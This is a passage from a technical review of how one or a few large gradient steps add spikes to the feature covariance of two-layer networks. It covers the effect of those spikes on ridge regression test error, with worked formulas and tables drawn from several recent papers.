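The angle between β̃ and w⋆ still tends to zero when n₀ ≥ d^(1+ε), so this remains a spiked random features model with c = 1 and alignment tending to one. Dandi and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing the trained weights with the simpler matrix does not change the limiting test error. This is plausible whether the spike uses β̃ or w⋆, because their difference in direction changes a unit's input on a typical example by only order √(d/n₀).

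### What the assumptions contribute

Gaussian inputs make the mean of the remainder computable. Integration by parts gives, for unit j,

E[yσ′⊥(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)x] = E[g′(⟨w⋆, x⟩)σ′⊥(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)]w⋆ + E[g(⟨w⋆, x⟩)σ″(⟨wⱼ, x⟩)]wⱼ,

and a Hermite expansion turns both expectations into powers of ⟨wⱼ, w⋆⟩, which is about 1/√d. The proofs also use the Gaussian assumption to bound the operator norm of X and to show that the inputs all have nearly the same length. Ba and colleagues expect that near-orthogonality of the inputs would be enough for their results.

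The same expansion explains why Dandi and colleagues (2024) assume an odd activation. If σ and g both have a quadratic part, the first expectation contains the term 4c₂g₂⟨wⱼ, w⋆⟩. Over all units, this adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, with operator norm of about

4s|c₂g₂|√(N/d)

for readout weights of size 1/√N. It does not depend on n₀, so no batch is large enough to remove it. For ReLU units and a ReLU target with its mean subtracted, it is about 0.16 when s = 1 and N = d. It vanishes for smaller step exponents, because s then tends to zero. An odd target also removes it, since g₂ is then zero.

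The mean of the target matters for a related reason. If the target has nonzero mean g₀, the second expectation contains 2c₂g₀, and the step multiplies the initial weights of unit j by 1 + 2c₂g₀ηaⱼ. At α = 1/2 this factor stays away from one, so it changes the whole bulk rather than adding a spike. With an odd activation, c₂ = 0 and the factor is one. Dandi and colleagues (2024) also assume a target with mean zero.

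If the activation is smooth, in the sense that its slope σ′ is Lipschitz, a small change in an input changes the slopes of all the units only slightly, which keeps the centred slope matrix and the vectors bᵢ under control. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so this argument does not apply to it directly. Dandi and colleagues (2024) also require a bounded target, which limits the influence of any one example on the average. In their simulations with ReLU, which is neither odd nor smooth in this sense, the predicted spectrum and test errors still matched the numerical results, so the restrictions on the activation may be stronger than necessary.

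Readout weights drawn from a finite set of values, scaled by 1/√N, avoid the logarithmic factor that the largest Gaussian weight brings into the product-of-norms bound. The readout weights also determine whether the initial output is small. Gaussian weights keep it small because their signs are random, but if all the readout weights are equal, the cancellation has to come from the activation. With uncentred ReLU, the initial output is then close to 0.399 on every input, which acts like a shift of all the labels by that amount. In their analysis of one and several steps, Dandi and colleagues (2023) avoid this by pairing units that start with the same first-layer weights and opposite readout weights. The initial output is then exactly zero, and the extra rank-one term from f₀ disappears.

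Unequal readout weights also make the bulk uneven across units when n₀ is proportional to d. The extra variance in row j is proportional to aⱼ², so a unit whose readout weight is three times the typical size has nine times the typical extra variance. In the model of Cui and colleagues, the single parameter c describes every row only because they start all the readout weights at the same value.

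## Regression error when the feature covariance has a spike

After the gradient step, ridge regression fits the readout to features whose covariance now has a spike. How much the spike lowers the error depends on its strength and on how much of the target lies along it. Linear regression is the simplest case. Let x be a vector of d features with mean zero and covariance Σ, and let the labels be

y = ⟨b, x⟩ + noise,

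where b is an unknown coefficient vector and the noise has variance ν². For the features of a network, N replaces d, and any part of the target that the features cannot express acts roughly like extra noise. In this notation the ridge estimate is

b̂ = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, with S = XᵀX/n.

The test error here is the average of ⟨b̂ − b, x⟩² over new inputs, which leaves out the noise in the test labels.

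### How a covariance determines the ridge error

In the proportional limit, ridge regression with penalty λ on n samples behaves as if it knew Σ exactly but used a larger penalty κ. This effective regularisation (unrelated to the ratio N/d written κ earlier) solves

κ = λ + κ · tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹]/n.

The equation comes from leaving out one sample at a time. Write Q = (S + λI)⁻¹, and let Q₋ᵢ be the same inverse without sample i. A standard formula for rank-one updates gives

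xᵢᵀQ = xᵢᵀQ₋ᵢ / (1 + xᵢᵀQ₋ᵢxᵢ/n).

Since xᵢ is independent of Q₋ᵢ, the term xᵢᵀQ₋ᵢxᵢ/n is close to δ = tr(ΣQ)/n for every sample. Averaging xᵢxᵢᵀQ over the samples then gives SQ ≈ ΣQ/(1 + δ). But SQ also equals I − λQ, and solving for Q yields

λQ ≈ κ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, with κ = λ(1 + δ).

Substituting this into the definition of δ gives the equation for κ. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) states the same equivalence in the form S(S + λI)⁻¹ ≃ Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

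Without label noise, the estimation error b − b̂ is exactly λQb. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, ridge regression therefore misses a fraction κ/(s + κ) of the coefficient on average. The test error weights the square of what it misses by s, the variance of the inputs in that direction. With D = tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²], the two parts of the error are

bias = κ² bᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻²b / (1 − D/n),

variance = ν² (D/n) / (1 − D/n).

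*High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections* (2023) gives the bias in this form, and *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022) gives the variance. The factor 1/(1 − D/n) appears because the error is quadratic in Q, so the fluctuations of Q around its average contribute to the error. The factor becomes large when the number of effective parameters is almost as large as the number of samples.

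*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) gives multiplicative error bounds for formulas of this kind, so the formulas remain accurate even when the bias or variance is close to zero. This is useful when the covariance has a spike, which can make the bias very small.

### The effect of one spike

Now let Σ = I + ℓvvᵀ and γ = d/n. Each eigenvalue s adds s/(s + κ) to the trace in the equation for κ. This is less than one however large s is, so a spike changes the trace divided by n by less than 1/n. A fixed number of spikes changes it by at most that number divided by n. The same argument applies to D, and in the limit κ and the variance take the values they would have without the spike:

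κ = λ + γκ/(1 + κ), D/n = γ/(1 + κ)².

The bias does change, because it weights each eigenvector by the target's coefficient along it. Two distributions of eigenvalues are involved here, and *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) states its ridge theorem in terms of both. One counts every eigenvalue equally and determines κ and the variance. The spike has weight 1/d in it, which vanishes. The other weights each eigenvalue by the squared coefficient of b along its eigenvector, and there the spike keeps the weight ⟨b, v⟩²/‖b‖². For a single spike the bias is

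κ² [ (‖b‖² − ⟨b, v⟩²)/(1 + κ)² + ⟨b, v⟩²(1 + ℓ)/(1 + ℓ + κ)² ] / (1 − γ/(1 + κ)²).

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) derives a version of this formula for models trained repeatedly on a mixture of real labels and their own predictions. Ordinary ridge regression is the limit in which all the labels are real. The paper assumes d > n, but the general formulas give the same expression for d < n.

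Take γ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and no label noise. The equation for κ reduces to κ² = 0.5, so κ = 0.707, and the factor 1/(1 − D/n) is 1.207. To compare different spikes fairly, fix the variance of the signal ⟨b, x⟩ at 1, so that b becomes shorter as the spike along it grows stronger. If the target lies entirely along the spike, the error is

1.207 · (0.707 / (1.707 + ℓ))².

Without a spike, ridge regression misses 41 per cent of the coefficient and the error is 0.207. With a spike of ℓ = 9, it misses 6.6 per cent and the error is 0.005. The table also gives the error when only half, or none, of the signal variance comes from the spike direction.

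| ℓ | Outlier in S? | All signal variance along the spike | Half | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.207 |
| 1 | yes | 0.082 | 0.145 | 0.207 |
| 2 | yes | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.207 |
| 9 | yes | 0.005 | 0.106 | 0.207 |

When the target is orthogonal to the spike, the error stays at 0.207 however strong the spike is. A target with a random direction behaves the same way, since its squared overlap with v is about 1/d. Garg and colleagues simulated such a case with a covariance whose largest eigenvalue grows like √d. This covariance violates the assumptions of their theorems, but the predicted errors still matched the simulated ones.

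The error also has no jump at the BBP threshold, which is 0.707 here. At ℓ = 0.5 the spike produces no outlier, but the error has already fallen by 40 per cent. A spike can affect prediction even when the empirical feature covariance has no outlier, because ridge regression uses all the eigenvectors of S together with the labels.

The size of the improvement in this example depends heavily on the fixed penalty. There are twice as many samples as dimensions and no label noise, so least squares with λ = 0 would recover b exactly, with or without a spike. With label noise, some penalty helps. For ν² = 0.1, the best penalty without a spike is λ = 0.05, which gives an error of 0.084. With ℓ = 9 and the target along the spike, the best penalty is about 0.76 and the error is 0.024. This larger penalty suppresses the noise in the other directions while shrinking the signal only slightly. With the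 best penalty in each case, the spike reduces the error by a factor of 3.6, compared with 39 in the noiseless example.

### More dimensions than samples

If d > n, many coefficient vectors fit the training labels exactly. As λ tends to zero, ridge regression selects the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution. The effective regularisation does not vanish in this limit but tends to γ − 1, and the test error becomes

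(1 − 1/γ) [ ‖b‖² − ⟨b, v⟩² + ⟨b, v⟩² · (1 + ℓ)γ²/(γ + ℓ)² ] + ν²/(γ − 1).

Li and Sonthalia (2025), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, prove an equivalent formula and conclude from it that alignment between the target and the spike can increase the error. They find that, for a fixed length of b, alignment reduces the error only if ℓ > γ(γ − 2). For general λ, the bias formula gives the condition ℓ > κ² − 1, which always holds in the example above because κ is below 1.

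With ‖b‖ held fixed, aligning the target with the spike can increase the error, but without label noise it always reduces the error as a share of the target's variance. For example, with γ = 5, ℓ = 5, ‖b‖ = 1 and no noise, the error is 1.2 for a target along the spike and 0.8 for an orthogonal one. The aligned target has variance 6, because the inputs vary more in its direction, while the orthogonal target has variance 1. The error is therefore 20 per cent of the variance for the aligned target and 80 per cent for the orthogonal one.

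The same applies to what Li and Sonthalia call catastrophic overfitting, in which the error of an aligned target goes to infinity as γ grows. It occurs when ℓ grows with γ but more slowly than γ². At ℓ = γ the error is about γ/4, but the target's variance is γ + 1, so the regression explains about three quarters of the variance. The absolute error is the relevant measure if the coefficients have a fixed meaning, as in a physical model. The share of variance explained is more informative for comparing features that predict the same labels, because the variance of the labels does not depend on the features.

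Li and Sonthalia also compare their condition with the condition for an outlier to appear, but they put the outlier threshold at ℓ = (1 + √γ)², the edge of the sample bulk, when it should be ℓ = √γ. With the correct threshold, the two conditions coincide at γ ≈ 2.62 instead of their 4.21. Below this ratio, alignment is still beneficial at fixed ‖b‖ for some spikes that are too weak to produce an outlier. Above it, alignment raises the absolute error for some spikes that do produce one.

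Suppose next that the spike grows with n while γ stays fixed. Predicting zero for every input has error ‖b‖² + ℓ⟨b, v⟩², which goes to infinity if b has a fixed component along v. The error of the minimum-norm solution stays bounded, so its ratio to the error of predicting zero tends to zero. This extends to any fixed number of growing spikes, provided that the target has a component along at least one of them. If ℓ grows in proportion to d, the noiseless error tends to

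(1 − 1/γ)(‖b‖² − ⟨b, v⟩²),

and the regression learns the component along the spike perfectly. It gains nothing on the rest of the target, where it still misses a share 1 − 1/γ of the variance.

### A random bulk plus a rank-one matrix

An earlier paper reached a different conclusion about the limit. Li and Sonthalia (2024), in *Generalization for Least Squares Regression with Simple Spiked Covariances*, wanted a simple model of the features after one gradient step, and wrote the n × d data matrix as

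X = A + θgvᵀ.

The bulk A represents the initial features, and the rank-one term represents what the gradient step adds. The entries of A have mean zero and variance τ²/d, and rotating its rows or columns does not change its distribution. The unit vectors g and v have one coordinate per sample and one per feature, in that order. In the earlier notation, the spike strength relative to the bulk is ℓ = γθ²/τ². Li and Sonthalia assume that A is independent of the rank-one term, but in a trained network both depend on the same inputs. They acknowledge this, and also that the bulk spectrum of the initial features generally differs from that of A.

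The analysis assumes that d/n converges to a constant, that 1 ≪ τ² ≪ d, and that θ²/τ² ≪ n. The spike can therefore stay bounded or grow more slowly than n. The examples also use the endpoints τ² = 1 and τ² = d.

In their main case the labels depend on the whole input and the regression has no penalty. If γ < 1 and the training and test data have the same distribution, the terms involving θ in their formula cancel, leaving an error of ν²γ/(1 − γ). This has to be so, because an invertible linear change of the features does not change the predictions of ordinary least squares. If γ > 1, their formula simplifies, up to terms smaller than 1/d, to

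(1 − 1/γ) [ (τ²/d)‖b‖² + (θ²/n)(τ²/(θ² + τ²))²⟨b, v⟩² ] + ν² [ 1/(γ − 1) + (1/n)(θ²/(θ² + τ²))² ].

The last term is the extra variance due to the spike. For a strong spike it is ν²/n, the usual variance added by estimating one more coefficient from n samples. It vanishes in the limit but can matter in small samples. Li and Sonthalia plot a case with d = 5,000, τ = 1, θ = √n, noise with standard deviation 5, and n between 50 and 200. At n = 50, the bulk contributes about 0.25 to the error and the spike about 0.48.

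The first bracket in the 2024 formula is too large when the target has a component along the spike. When b = v and θ is much larger than τ, the combination gᵀX/θ of the training inputs equals v plus a vector of length about τ/θ. The minimum-norm solution without noise is the projection of b onto the span of the training inputs, so it differs from b by a vector of length at most about τ/θ. The bulk part of the error is then at most about (τ²/d)(τ²/θ²), far below the (1 − 1/γ)τ²/d in the 2024 formula. The 2025 formula includes this reduction. For θ = τ, γ = 2 and b = v, it gives half the noiseless error of the 2024 formula.

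Li and Sonthalia (2024) conclude that in this case the spike affects the error of finite matrices but not the limit, because the limiting histogram of eigenvalues does not include the spike. That argument is valid for κ and the variance, but the bias depends on the spike through ⟨b, v⟩. The bias vanishes under their assumptions because τ² ≪ d makes the variance of each bulk coordinate tend to zero, and the entire noiseless error vanishes with it. If the bulk coordinates keep a variance of order one, a spike of fixed strength changes the limiting error whenever γ > 1 and the target has a fixed component along the spike. For γ < 1, the spike changes the limiting error only if the penalty is positive.

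In their other case, the labels depend only on the spike part of the input, and here they do find an effect in the limit. With τ² = d, θ = τ√n and no penalty, the error tends to

(γν² + ⟨b, v⟩²)/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

(ν² + γ⟨b, v⟩²)/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Along v, each input is the sum of a spike part that determines the label and a bulk part that does not affect it. Because the regression uses only the sum, the bulk part acts like label noise of variance ⟨b, v⟩² during training and adds another ⟨b, v⟩² to the prediction error. In simulations with a fixed penalty, the error as a function of d/n peaked at a ratio determined by the penalty and the bulk variance. The expression for the peak does not include the spike strength.

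The 2025 paper covers intermediate cases, in which the labels give weight α₁ to the spike part and α₂ to the bulk part. For γ < 1 and bulk variance one, the mismatch acts like label noise of variance

(α₁ − α₂)²⟨b, v⟩² · ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

Greater alignment then adds noise, unless the weights are equal. Li and Sonthalia also trained three-layer ReLU networks on such labels and found that greater alignment lowered the test error when the weight on the spike part was 1, but raised it when the weight was 0.1 or 10. So a spike along a predictive direction can still increase the test error if the bulk obscures the quantity that the labels depend on.

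### Spiked inputs in a linear network

In a linear network, the spike can come from the data, before any training. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies f(x) = aᵀWx with input covariance proportional to I + ℓvvᵀ and noiseless linear labels. Both layers are trained together from very small initial weights. If d > n, the product Wᵀa converges to the minimum-norm solution, and the paper's error formula agrees with the one above. Simulations with 3,000 input dimensions and 3,000 hidden units closely match the formula.

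For d/n = 3 and ℓ = 20, the error is 67 per cent of the label variance when the target is orthogonal to the spike, the same as without a spike, and about 1 per cent when the target lies along the spike. When the cosine between the target and the spike is 0.3, the error is 22 per cent. Only 9 per cent of the squared length of b then lies along the spike, but this component accounts for about two thirds of the label variance because the inputs vary so much in that direction.

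The spike also changes the order in which the network learns. While the weights are small, the gradient pushes the first layer towards the average of yx, which is Σb. Multiplying by Σ scales the component of b along the spike by a factor of 1 + ℓ. With the same cosine of 0.3 and ℓ = 20, the target b is about 73 degrees from the spike, while Σb is about 9 degrees from it. The network first learns a direction close to the spike, more than six times faster than it would learn the target if there were no spike, and then turns towards b. This second phase is absent if b is exactly parallel or orthogonal to the spike.

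Watanabe and colleagues derive the two phases for fixed d and infinitely many samples, so their theory of the dynamics does not cover the proportional limit used for the error. In the error formula, training the first layer gives no advantage, because the network ends with the same predictor as minimum-norm regression on the raw inputs. A spike in the inputs improves both equally.

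## Constant step size: one spike and a model that stays linear

With a constant step size (α = 0), one gradient step can give the feature covariance a new outlier and lower the test error of ridge regression, but in the limit the fitted network remains a linear function of the input plus noise. Each hidden unit's weight vector moves by only about 1/√N, but all N move along the same direction β, so together they add a spike of constant strength.

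### From weights to features

The linearised covariance of a random network requires only that W has a bounded operator norm and nearly orthogonal rows of length close to one. The weights still satisfy these conditions after a constant step. Ba and colleagues therefore insert W₁ into the same formula. For an odd activation, the population feature covariance C satisfies

‖C − μ₁²W₁W₁ᵀ − μ₂²I‖op → 0.

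The eigenvectors of C are then approximately those of W₁W₁ᵀ, and each eigenvalue is multiplied by μ₁² and shifted by μ₂². If s₁ is the outlying singular value of W₁, C has an outlier at

λ₁ = μ₁²s₁² + μ₂².

It appears under the same condition as the outlier in the weights, θ > κ^(1/4), where θ is the strength of the weight spike and κ = N/d.

The same description applies to any fixed number of steps on one batch. Wang and colleagues write the trained weights as approximately W₀ + ημ₁aβᵀ, where η is now the sum of the step sizes. The steps add up because the network's output barely changes. After a total step η, the output on an input x has changed by about ημ₁²⟨β, x⟩/√N. The error on each example is still almost exactly the label, so the next gradient is nearly the same as the first. The features can therefore acquire an outlier while the network, with its original readout weights, still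 predicts almost zero everywhere.

### The outlier in a finite sample

Conjecture 4 of Ba and colleagues concerns the conjugate kernel FFᵀ/N on n fresh inputs. Let X̃ contain the fresh inputs and ỹ their labels, and define the Gaussian features

F̄ = μ₁X̃W₁ᵀ + μ₂Z,

where Z has independent standard Gaussian entries. The conjecture assumes an odd activation and a constant step size. It states that, after division by √N, every singular value of F differs from the corresponding one of F̄ by an amount that tends to zero. It also states that the top left singular vectors of the two matrices have the same limiting squared overlap with the normalised labels.

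Ba and colleagues supported this with a simulation that used softplus units, log(1 + eᶻ), a tanh target, η = 2, n = 1.5d and N = 1.25d. The bulk of the conjugate kernel did not change during training. One outlier appeared at the position calculated from the Gaussian features, and its eigenvector correlated with the labels as predicted. The conjecture assumes an odd activation and softplus is not odd, so the agreement extends beyond the conjecture's assumptions.

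Wang and colleagues then proved the prediction for inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates and a single-index target with label noise. Their theorem assumes that

- d, N and n grow in proportion, with as many fresh samples as training samples (n₀ = n);
- the activation and the target function each have mean zero, variance one, a nonzero linear coefficient, no quadratic coefficient and two bounded derivatives;
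- the initial weights are Gaussian, and the number of steps and their sizes stay fixed.

Write γ = N/n, and let H be the limiting distribution of the bulk eigenvalues of C. The conjugate kernel has an outlier if and only if

θ > κ^(1/4) and γ ∫ t²/(λ₁ − t)² dH(t) < 1.

The first condition concerns the weights, while the second is the earlier condition for a population outlier to survive sampling noise. The theorem gives the outlier's position as an integral over H. Because H comes from a Marchenko–Pastur law, this integral has a closed form, and the outlier of FᵀF/n lies at

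λ₁ · [1 + γ(1/θ² + (μ₂²/μ₁²)/(κ + θ²))].

Dividing by γ gives the corresponding eigenvalue of FFᵀ/N.

For the eigenvector û of this outlier, the theorem's formula can be rearranged into four factors. The squared cosine of the angle between û and the label vector ỹ tends to

(g₁²/E[y²]) · ⟨v̂, w⋆⟩² · (μ₁²s₁²/λ₁) · (1 − γ ∫ t²/(λ₁ − t)² dH(t)).

The first factor is the linear share of the label variance, and the second is the squared overlap between the learned weight direction and the target. The third is below one because some of the outlier's variance comes from the activation's nonlinear part and is unrelated to the labels. The fourth accounts for the finite number of fresh samples. None exceeds one, so û cannot align with the labels more closely than the best linear function of the inputs does.

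One of the simulations of Wang and colleagues used d = 1,600, N = 2,400, n = 2,000 and the error function erf for both the activation and the target, with a total step of 2. With erf scaled to variance one and no label noise, the formulas give the following values for this and other total steps:

| Total step η | Largest singular value of W₁ | Largest eigenvalue of FFᵀ/N | Squared cosine with the labels |
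|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.22 (no outlier) | 6.54 (no outlier) | – |
| 1 | 2.24 | 6.54 (no outlier) | – |
| 2 | 3.00 | 8.35 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 22.2 | 0.46 |

An outlier appears in the weights once η exceeds 0.88, but it appears in the conjugate kernel only once η exceeds 1.26. Between these values, the population feature covariance has an outlier that does not show up with 2,000 samples. Increasing η further cannot raise the squared cosine above 0.49, because the squared overlap between β and w⋆ is 0.53 with 1.25 training samples per input dimension.

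In the simulation, one outlier appeared at the predicted position. A second simulation used tanh units and a softplus target, with d = 2,048, N = 1,024, a step size of 0.2 and 512 to 4,096 samples. Averages over ten runs followed the theoretical curves. Above the threshold, the alignment increased with the number of steps and the number of samples.

### How much of the conjecture this settles

The theorem confirms the two predictions that matter most here, the position of the outlier and its eigenvector's overlap with the labels. It is more general than the conjecture in that it allows several steps and activations that are not odd, as long as their quadratic coefficient is zero.

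But the theorem covers fewer targets than the conjecture. The conjecture allows any Lipschitz target with a bounded second moment, including one that depends on many directions. The theorem requires a single-index target without a quadratic part, which Wang and colleagues call a representative setting. The condition on the quadratic part is probably unnecessary, because if the activation has no quadratic part, the target's quadratic part drops out of the covariance between features and labels. The simulation with a softplus target, which does have a quadratic part, also matched the theory.

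F and F̄ have the same limiting bulk and the same outlier, so if the nonzero part of the bulk is a single interval, their corresponding singular values must agree in the limit, although the theorem does not compare them one by one. Neither the conjecture nor the theorem covers activations with a quadratic part, such as softplus.

The proof is difficult mainly because nonlinear features can be uncorrelated without being independent, since the entries within a row of F all depend on the same input. Standard proofs split each row into a component along the spike and a remainder, and treat the two as independent. Wang and colleagues instead subtract a large multiple of the projection onto the spike direction inside the resolvent. This keeps the modified resolvent bounded near the outlier, whose position then follows from the determinant of a small matrix. They append the label vector to the feature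 matrix as an extra column to find the alignment with the labels.

### Why the fitted predictor stays linear

An outlier that aligns with the labels might suggest that the network has begun to learn the target's nonlinear shape. At a constant step size it has not. The step changes unit j's input by

δⱼ = ημ₁aⱼ⟨β, x⟩,

which is of order 1/√N. Expanding the activation around the unit's initial input z gives

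σ(z + δⱼ) ≈ σ(z) + σ′(z)δⱼ + ½σ″(z)δⱼ².

With N = 10,000, the first-order changes are about 0.01 per unit. Over all units they form a vector of length about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is large enough to produce an outlier. The second-order changes are about 0.0001 per unit, and their vector has length about 0.01. The features therefore gain a visible component proportional to ⟨β, x⟩, while the component proportional to ⟨β, x⟩² vanishes as the width grows. The entries of the outlier's eigenvector are the values of a noisy linear function on the n inputs, so the eigenvector correlates with the labels only through their linear part.

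Theorem 5 of Ba and colleagues assumes an odd activation, a single-index target with a nonzero linear part, and separate data for the two stages. Under these assumptions, after any fixed number of constant-size steps and for every ridge penalty λ > 0, the features σ(Wx) and the Gaussian features μ₁Wx + μ₂ξ give the same limiting test error, where W is the trained weight matrix.

The proof extends the argument of Hu and Lu, who replaced the features one sample at a time. Their central limit theorem holds for any weights, random or not, that have a bounded operator norm and inner products of order 1/√d, up to logarithms, between different units and between each unit and w⋆. A change in the weights preserves these properties if its operator norm is bounded and no single unit moves by more than order 1/√d, again up to logarithms. Constant-size steps satisfy both conditions with high probability.

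However, Hu and Lu used the independence of the Gaussian weights to bound the individual readout weights. Ba and colleagues prove a new bound for trained weights by adding one unit to the network and estimating the readout weight that the regression would give it. They believe some extra work would remove the assumption that the activation is odd.

The Gaussian features are still linear in x apart from independent noise, so the nonlinear part of the target, P>₁f⋆, stays in the error just as it does before training. Fact 6 of Ba and colleagues states this as

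R ≥ ‖P>₁f⋆‖²,

for every ratio of n and N to d and every λ > 0. Neither more samples in proportion to d nor a larger constant step can remove it.

### How much the step reduces the error

Within this limit, the step does help. Theorem 7 of Ba and colleagues compares ridge regression before and after one step with the same penalty λ. Under the assumptions of Theorem 5,

R₀(λ) − R₁(λ) → δ ≥ 0,

and δ is zero if and only if μ₁, g₁ or η is zero. The theorem's assumptions already exclude the first two cases. Choosing the penalty separately for each set of features would not reverse the result. The trained features already do at least as well with the penalty that is best for the initial ones.

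Ba and colleagues calculate δ with operator-valued free probability, a method for sums and products of large random matrices arranged in blocks. The ridge formulas for a spiked covariance give a more direct view. On average, the fitted predictor's coefficient along w⋆ is g₁ times

p = 1 − τ w⋆ᵀ(W₁ᵀW₁ + τI)⁻¹w⋆,

where τ is the effective regularisation plus μ₂², all divided by μ₁². A single spike does not change τ in the limit. Let p₀ be the value of p before the step, and let ρ² be the squared overlap of β with w⋆. Updating the inverse for the rank-one change in W gives

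p₁ = p₀ + ρ²(1 − p₀) · θ²p₀/(κ + θ²p₀).

The step recovers part of the missing fraction 1 − p₀. The gain is proportional to ρ². As in linear regression, it increases smoothly with the spike strength θ, including at the outlier threshold.

For example, take tanh units and a ReLU target with its mean subtracted, label noise of standard deviation 0.1, n = n₀ = 5d, N = 2d and λ = 0.01. An outlier appears in the weights only when η exceeds about 3.5. The same ridge formulas give:

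| Step size η | Outlier in W₁? | Fraction p recovered | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0.905 | 0.151 |
| 2 | no | 0.918 | 0.148 |
| 4 | yes | 0.939 | 0.143 |
| η → ∞ after the limit | yes | 0.979 | 0.133 |

The lower bound from Fact 6 is 0.091. Most of the remaining gap in the last row comes from fitting the readout with only 2.5 samples per weight, and the nonlinear part of the target acts like label noise in that fit.

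Ba and colleagues also study δ at extreme ratios. If n/d tends to infinity after the proportional limit, δ increases with η. If N/d tends to infinity instead, δ tends to zero. They suggest that this is because wide random networks already have a lower error, so there is less to gain. The formula for p₁ suggests a more direct reason. For large κ, W₀ᵀW₀ is close to κI, while the strength of the spike does not depend on κ, so a step of fixed size becomes negligible relative to the initial weights.

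The simulations, with d = 512 and results averaged over 50 runs, agree with these predictions. With tanh units, a softplus target, N = 2d, λ = 0.0001 and noise of standard deviation 0.25, larger steps gave lower errors. With a ReLU target, n = 5d, λ = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the improvement was clearest for networks that were not too wide.

### Longer training

Theorem 5 holds the number of steps fixed as the dimensions grow, so it doesn't cover long training at a given size. Ba and colleagues tested this case in two experiments with ReLU units, N = 2d and small steps. With a tanh target, η = 0.2 and λ = 0.001, predictions based on the Gaussian features matched the test error well early in a 50-step run. These predictions used the spectrum of the actual finite weight matrices, so they were not purely asymptotic.

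In the other experiment, the target was also a ReLU, with d = 512, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and between 2,048 and 32,768 samples. Ba and colleagues measured the fitted predictor's correlation with each of the target's linear and nonlinear parts. The predictor learned the linear part first. After about 30 steps, it began to learn the nonlinear part, and the equivalence failed, with the Gaussian features starting to overestimate the test error.

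Ba and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Under this scaling of the network, the weights have to move far from their initial values before the training loss becomes small. As they move, the units stop being nearly orthogonal, and the features can represent nonlinear functions that the Gaussian features cannot. At finite width, either many small steps or one sufficiently large step can have this effect.

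## Growing step sizes: one spike for each polynomial degree

At a constant step size, each unit's input moves by only about 1/√N, and the quadratic part of the resulting change in the features vanishes. If the step size η grows like N^α with 0 < α < 1/2, the shift is of order N^(α−1/2), which still tends to zero, but slowly enough that its higher powers can matter when summed over N units. Moniri and colleagues proved that the features gain a quadratic spike once α exceeds 1/4, a cubic one once α exceeds 1/3, and so on. The network can then fit nonlinear parts of the target with a number of samples proportional to d.

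### Expanding the trained features

For one hidden unit and one fresh input x, the step again shifts the activation's input from z = ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ to z + δ, where

δ = ημ₁aⱼ⟨β, x⟩,

up to a contribution from ηΔ, which vanishes in operator norm for α < 1/2. The effect on the quadratic Hermite polynomial is

H₂(z + δ) = H₂(z) + 2δz + δ².

The term H₂(z) belongs to the untrained features. The other two terms, 2δz and δ², each form a matrix over all inputs and units. With N = 10,000 and α = 0.29, δ is about 0.14 and δ² about 0.02, so a typical entry 2δz is more than ten times as large as δ². But the entries 2δz have random signs and largely cancel, while δ² is never negative, so the δ² matrix has the larger operator norm.

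The same happens at every degree. H_k(z + δ) equals H_k(z), plus δᵏ, plus mixed terms in which a power of δ multiplies a lower Hermite polynomial of z. The mixed terms average to zero over z. What survives is the average response of the activation to the shift,

E[σ(z + δ)] = Σₖ cₖδᵏ,

where c₀ = 0 by assumption and c₁ = μ₁.

Let X̃ contain the n fresh inputs, and let v^∘k denote v with each entry raised to the power k. Over all inputs and units, δᵏ forms the rank-one matrix (ημ₁)ᵏ(X̃β)^∘k(a^∘k)ᵀ. Each mixed term is obtained from a Hermite polynomial of X̃W₀ᵀ, a matrix with operator norm about √n, by rescaling its rows by powers of ⟨β, xᵢ⟩ and its columns by powers of ημ₁aⱼ. This rescaling multiplies the norm by at most N^(α−1/2) up to logarithms, so every mixed term is negligible compared with √n.

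Theorem 3.1 of Moniri and colleagues puts these pieces together. Suppose that n₀ = n and that, for some whole number ℓ ≥ 1,

(ℓ − 1)/(2ℓ) < α < ℓ/(2ℓ + 2).

Then the trained features F are close to

F_ℓ = F₀ + Σₖ μ₁ᵏcₖηᵏ (X̃β)^∘k (a^∘k)ᵀ, with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where F₀ = σ(X̃W₀ᵀ) contains the untrained features, and the error satisfies

‖F − F_ℓ‖op = o(√n)

with probability tending to one. Each coefficient contains μ₁ᵏ from the gradient and cₖ from the activation. If cₖ = 0, the spike of degree k is missing. Tanh produces no even spikes, and ReLU produces no odd ones after the linear spike.

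The theorem assumes that the first three derivatives of σ exist almost everywhere and are bounded, and that k!cₖ² falls faster than k^(−3/2). Centred ReLU satisfies these assumptions, and σ need not be odd. The proof truncates the Hermite expansion at a degree that grows slightly more slowly than log n. Its bound on the rest of the expansion falls only as an inverse power of log n, so the theorem guarantees little about how close F and F_ℓ are at realistic sizes.

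### Where the thresholds come from

The operator norm of a rank-one matrix is the product of the lengths of its two vectors. The vector (X̃β)^∘k has n entries of order one and so has length of order √n. The vector a^∘k has N entries of order N^(−k/2), which gives a length of order N^((1−k)/2). Multiplying by ηᵏ = N^(kα) and dividing by √n, the norm of the untrained features, gives the relative size of the spike:

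N^(kα − (k−1)/2).

This grows with N exactly when α > (k − 1)/(2k). For α = 0.29, which lies between 1/4 and 1/3, the sizes are as follows, leaving out constants:

| Degree k | Threshold for α | Relative size at α = 0.29 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | N^0.29 | 14 | 55 |
| 2 | 1/4 | N^0.08 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | N^(−0.13) | 0.30 | 0.17 |
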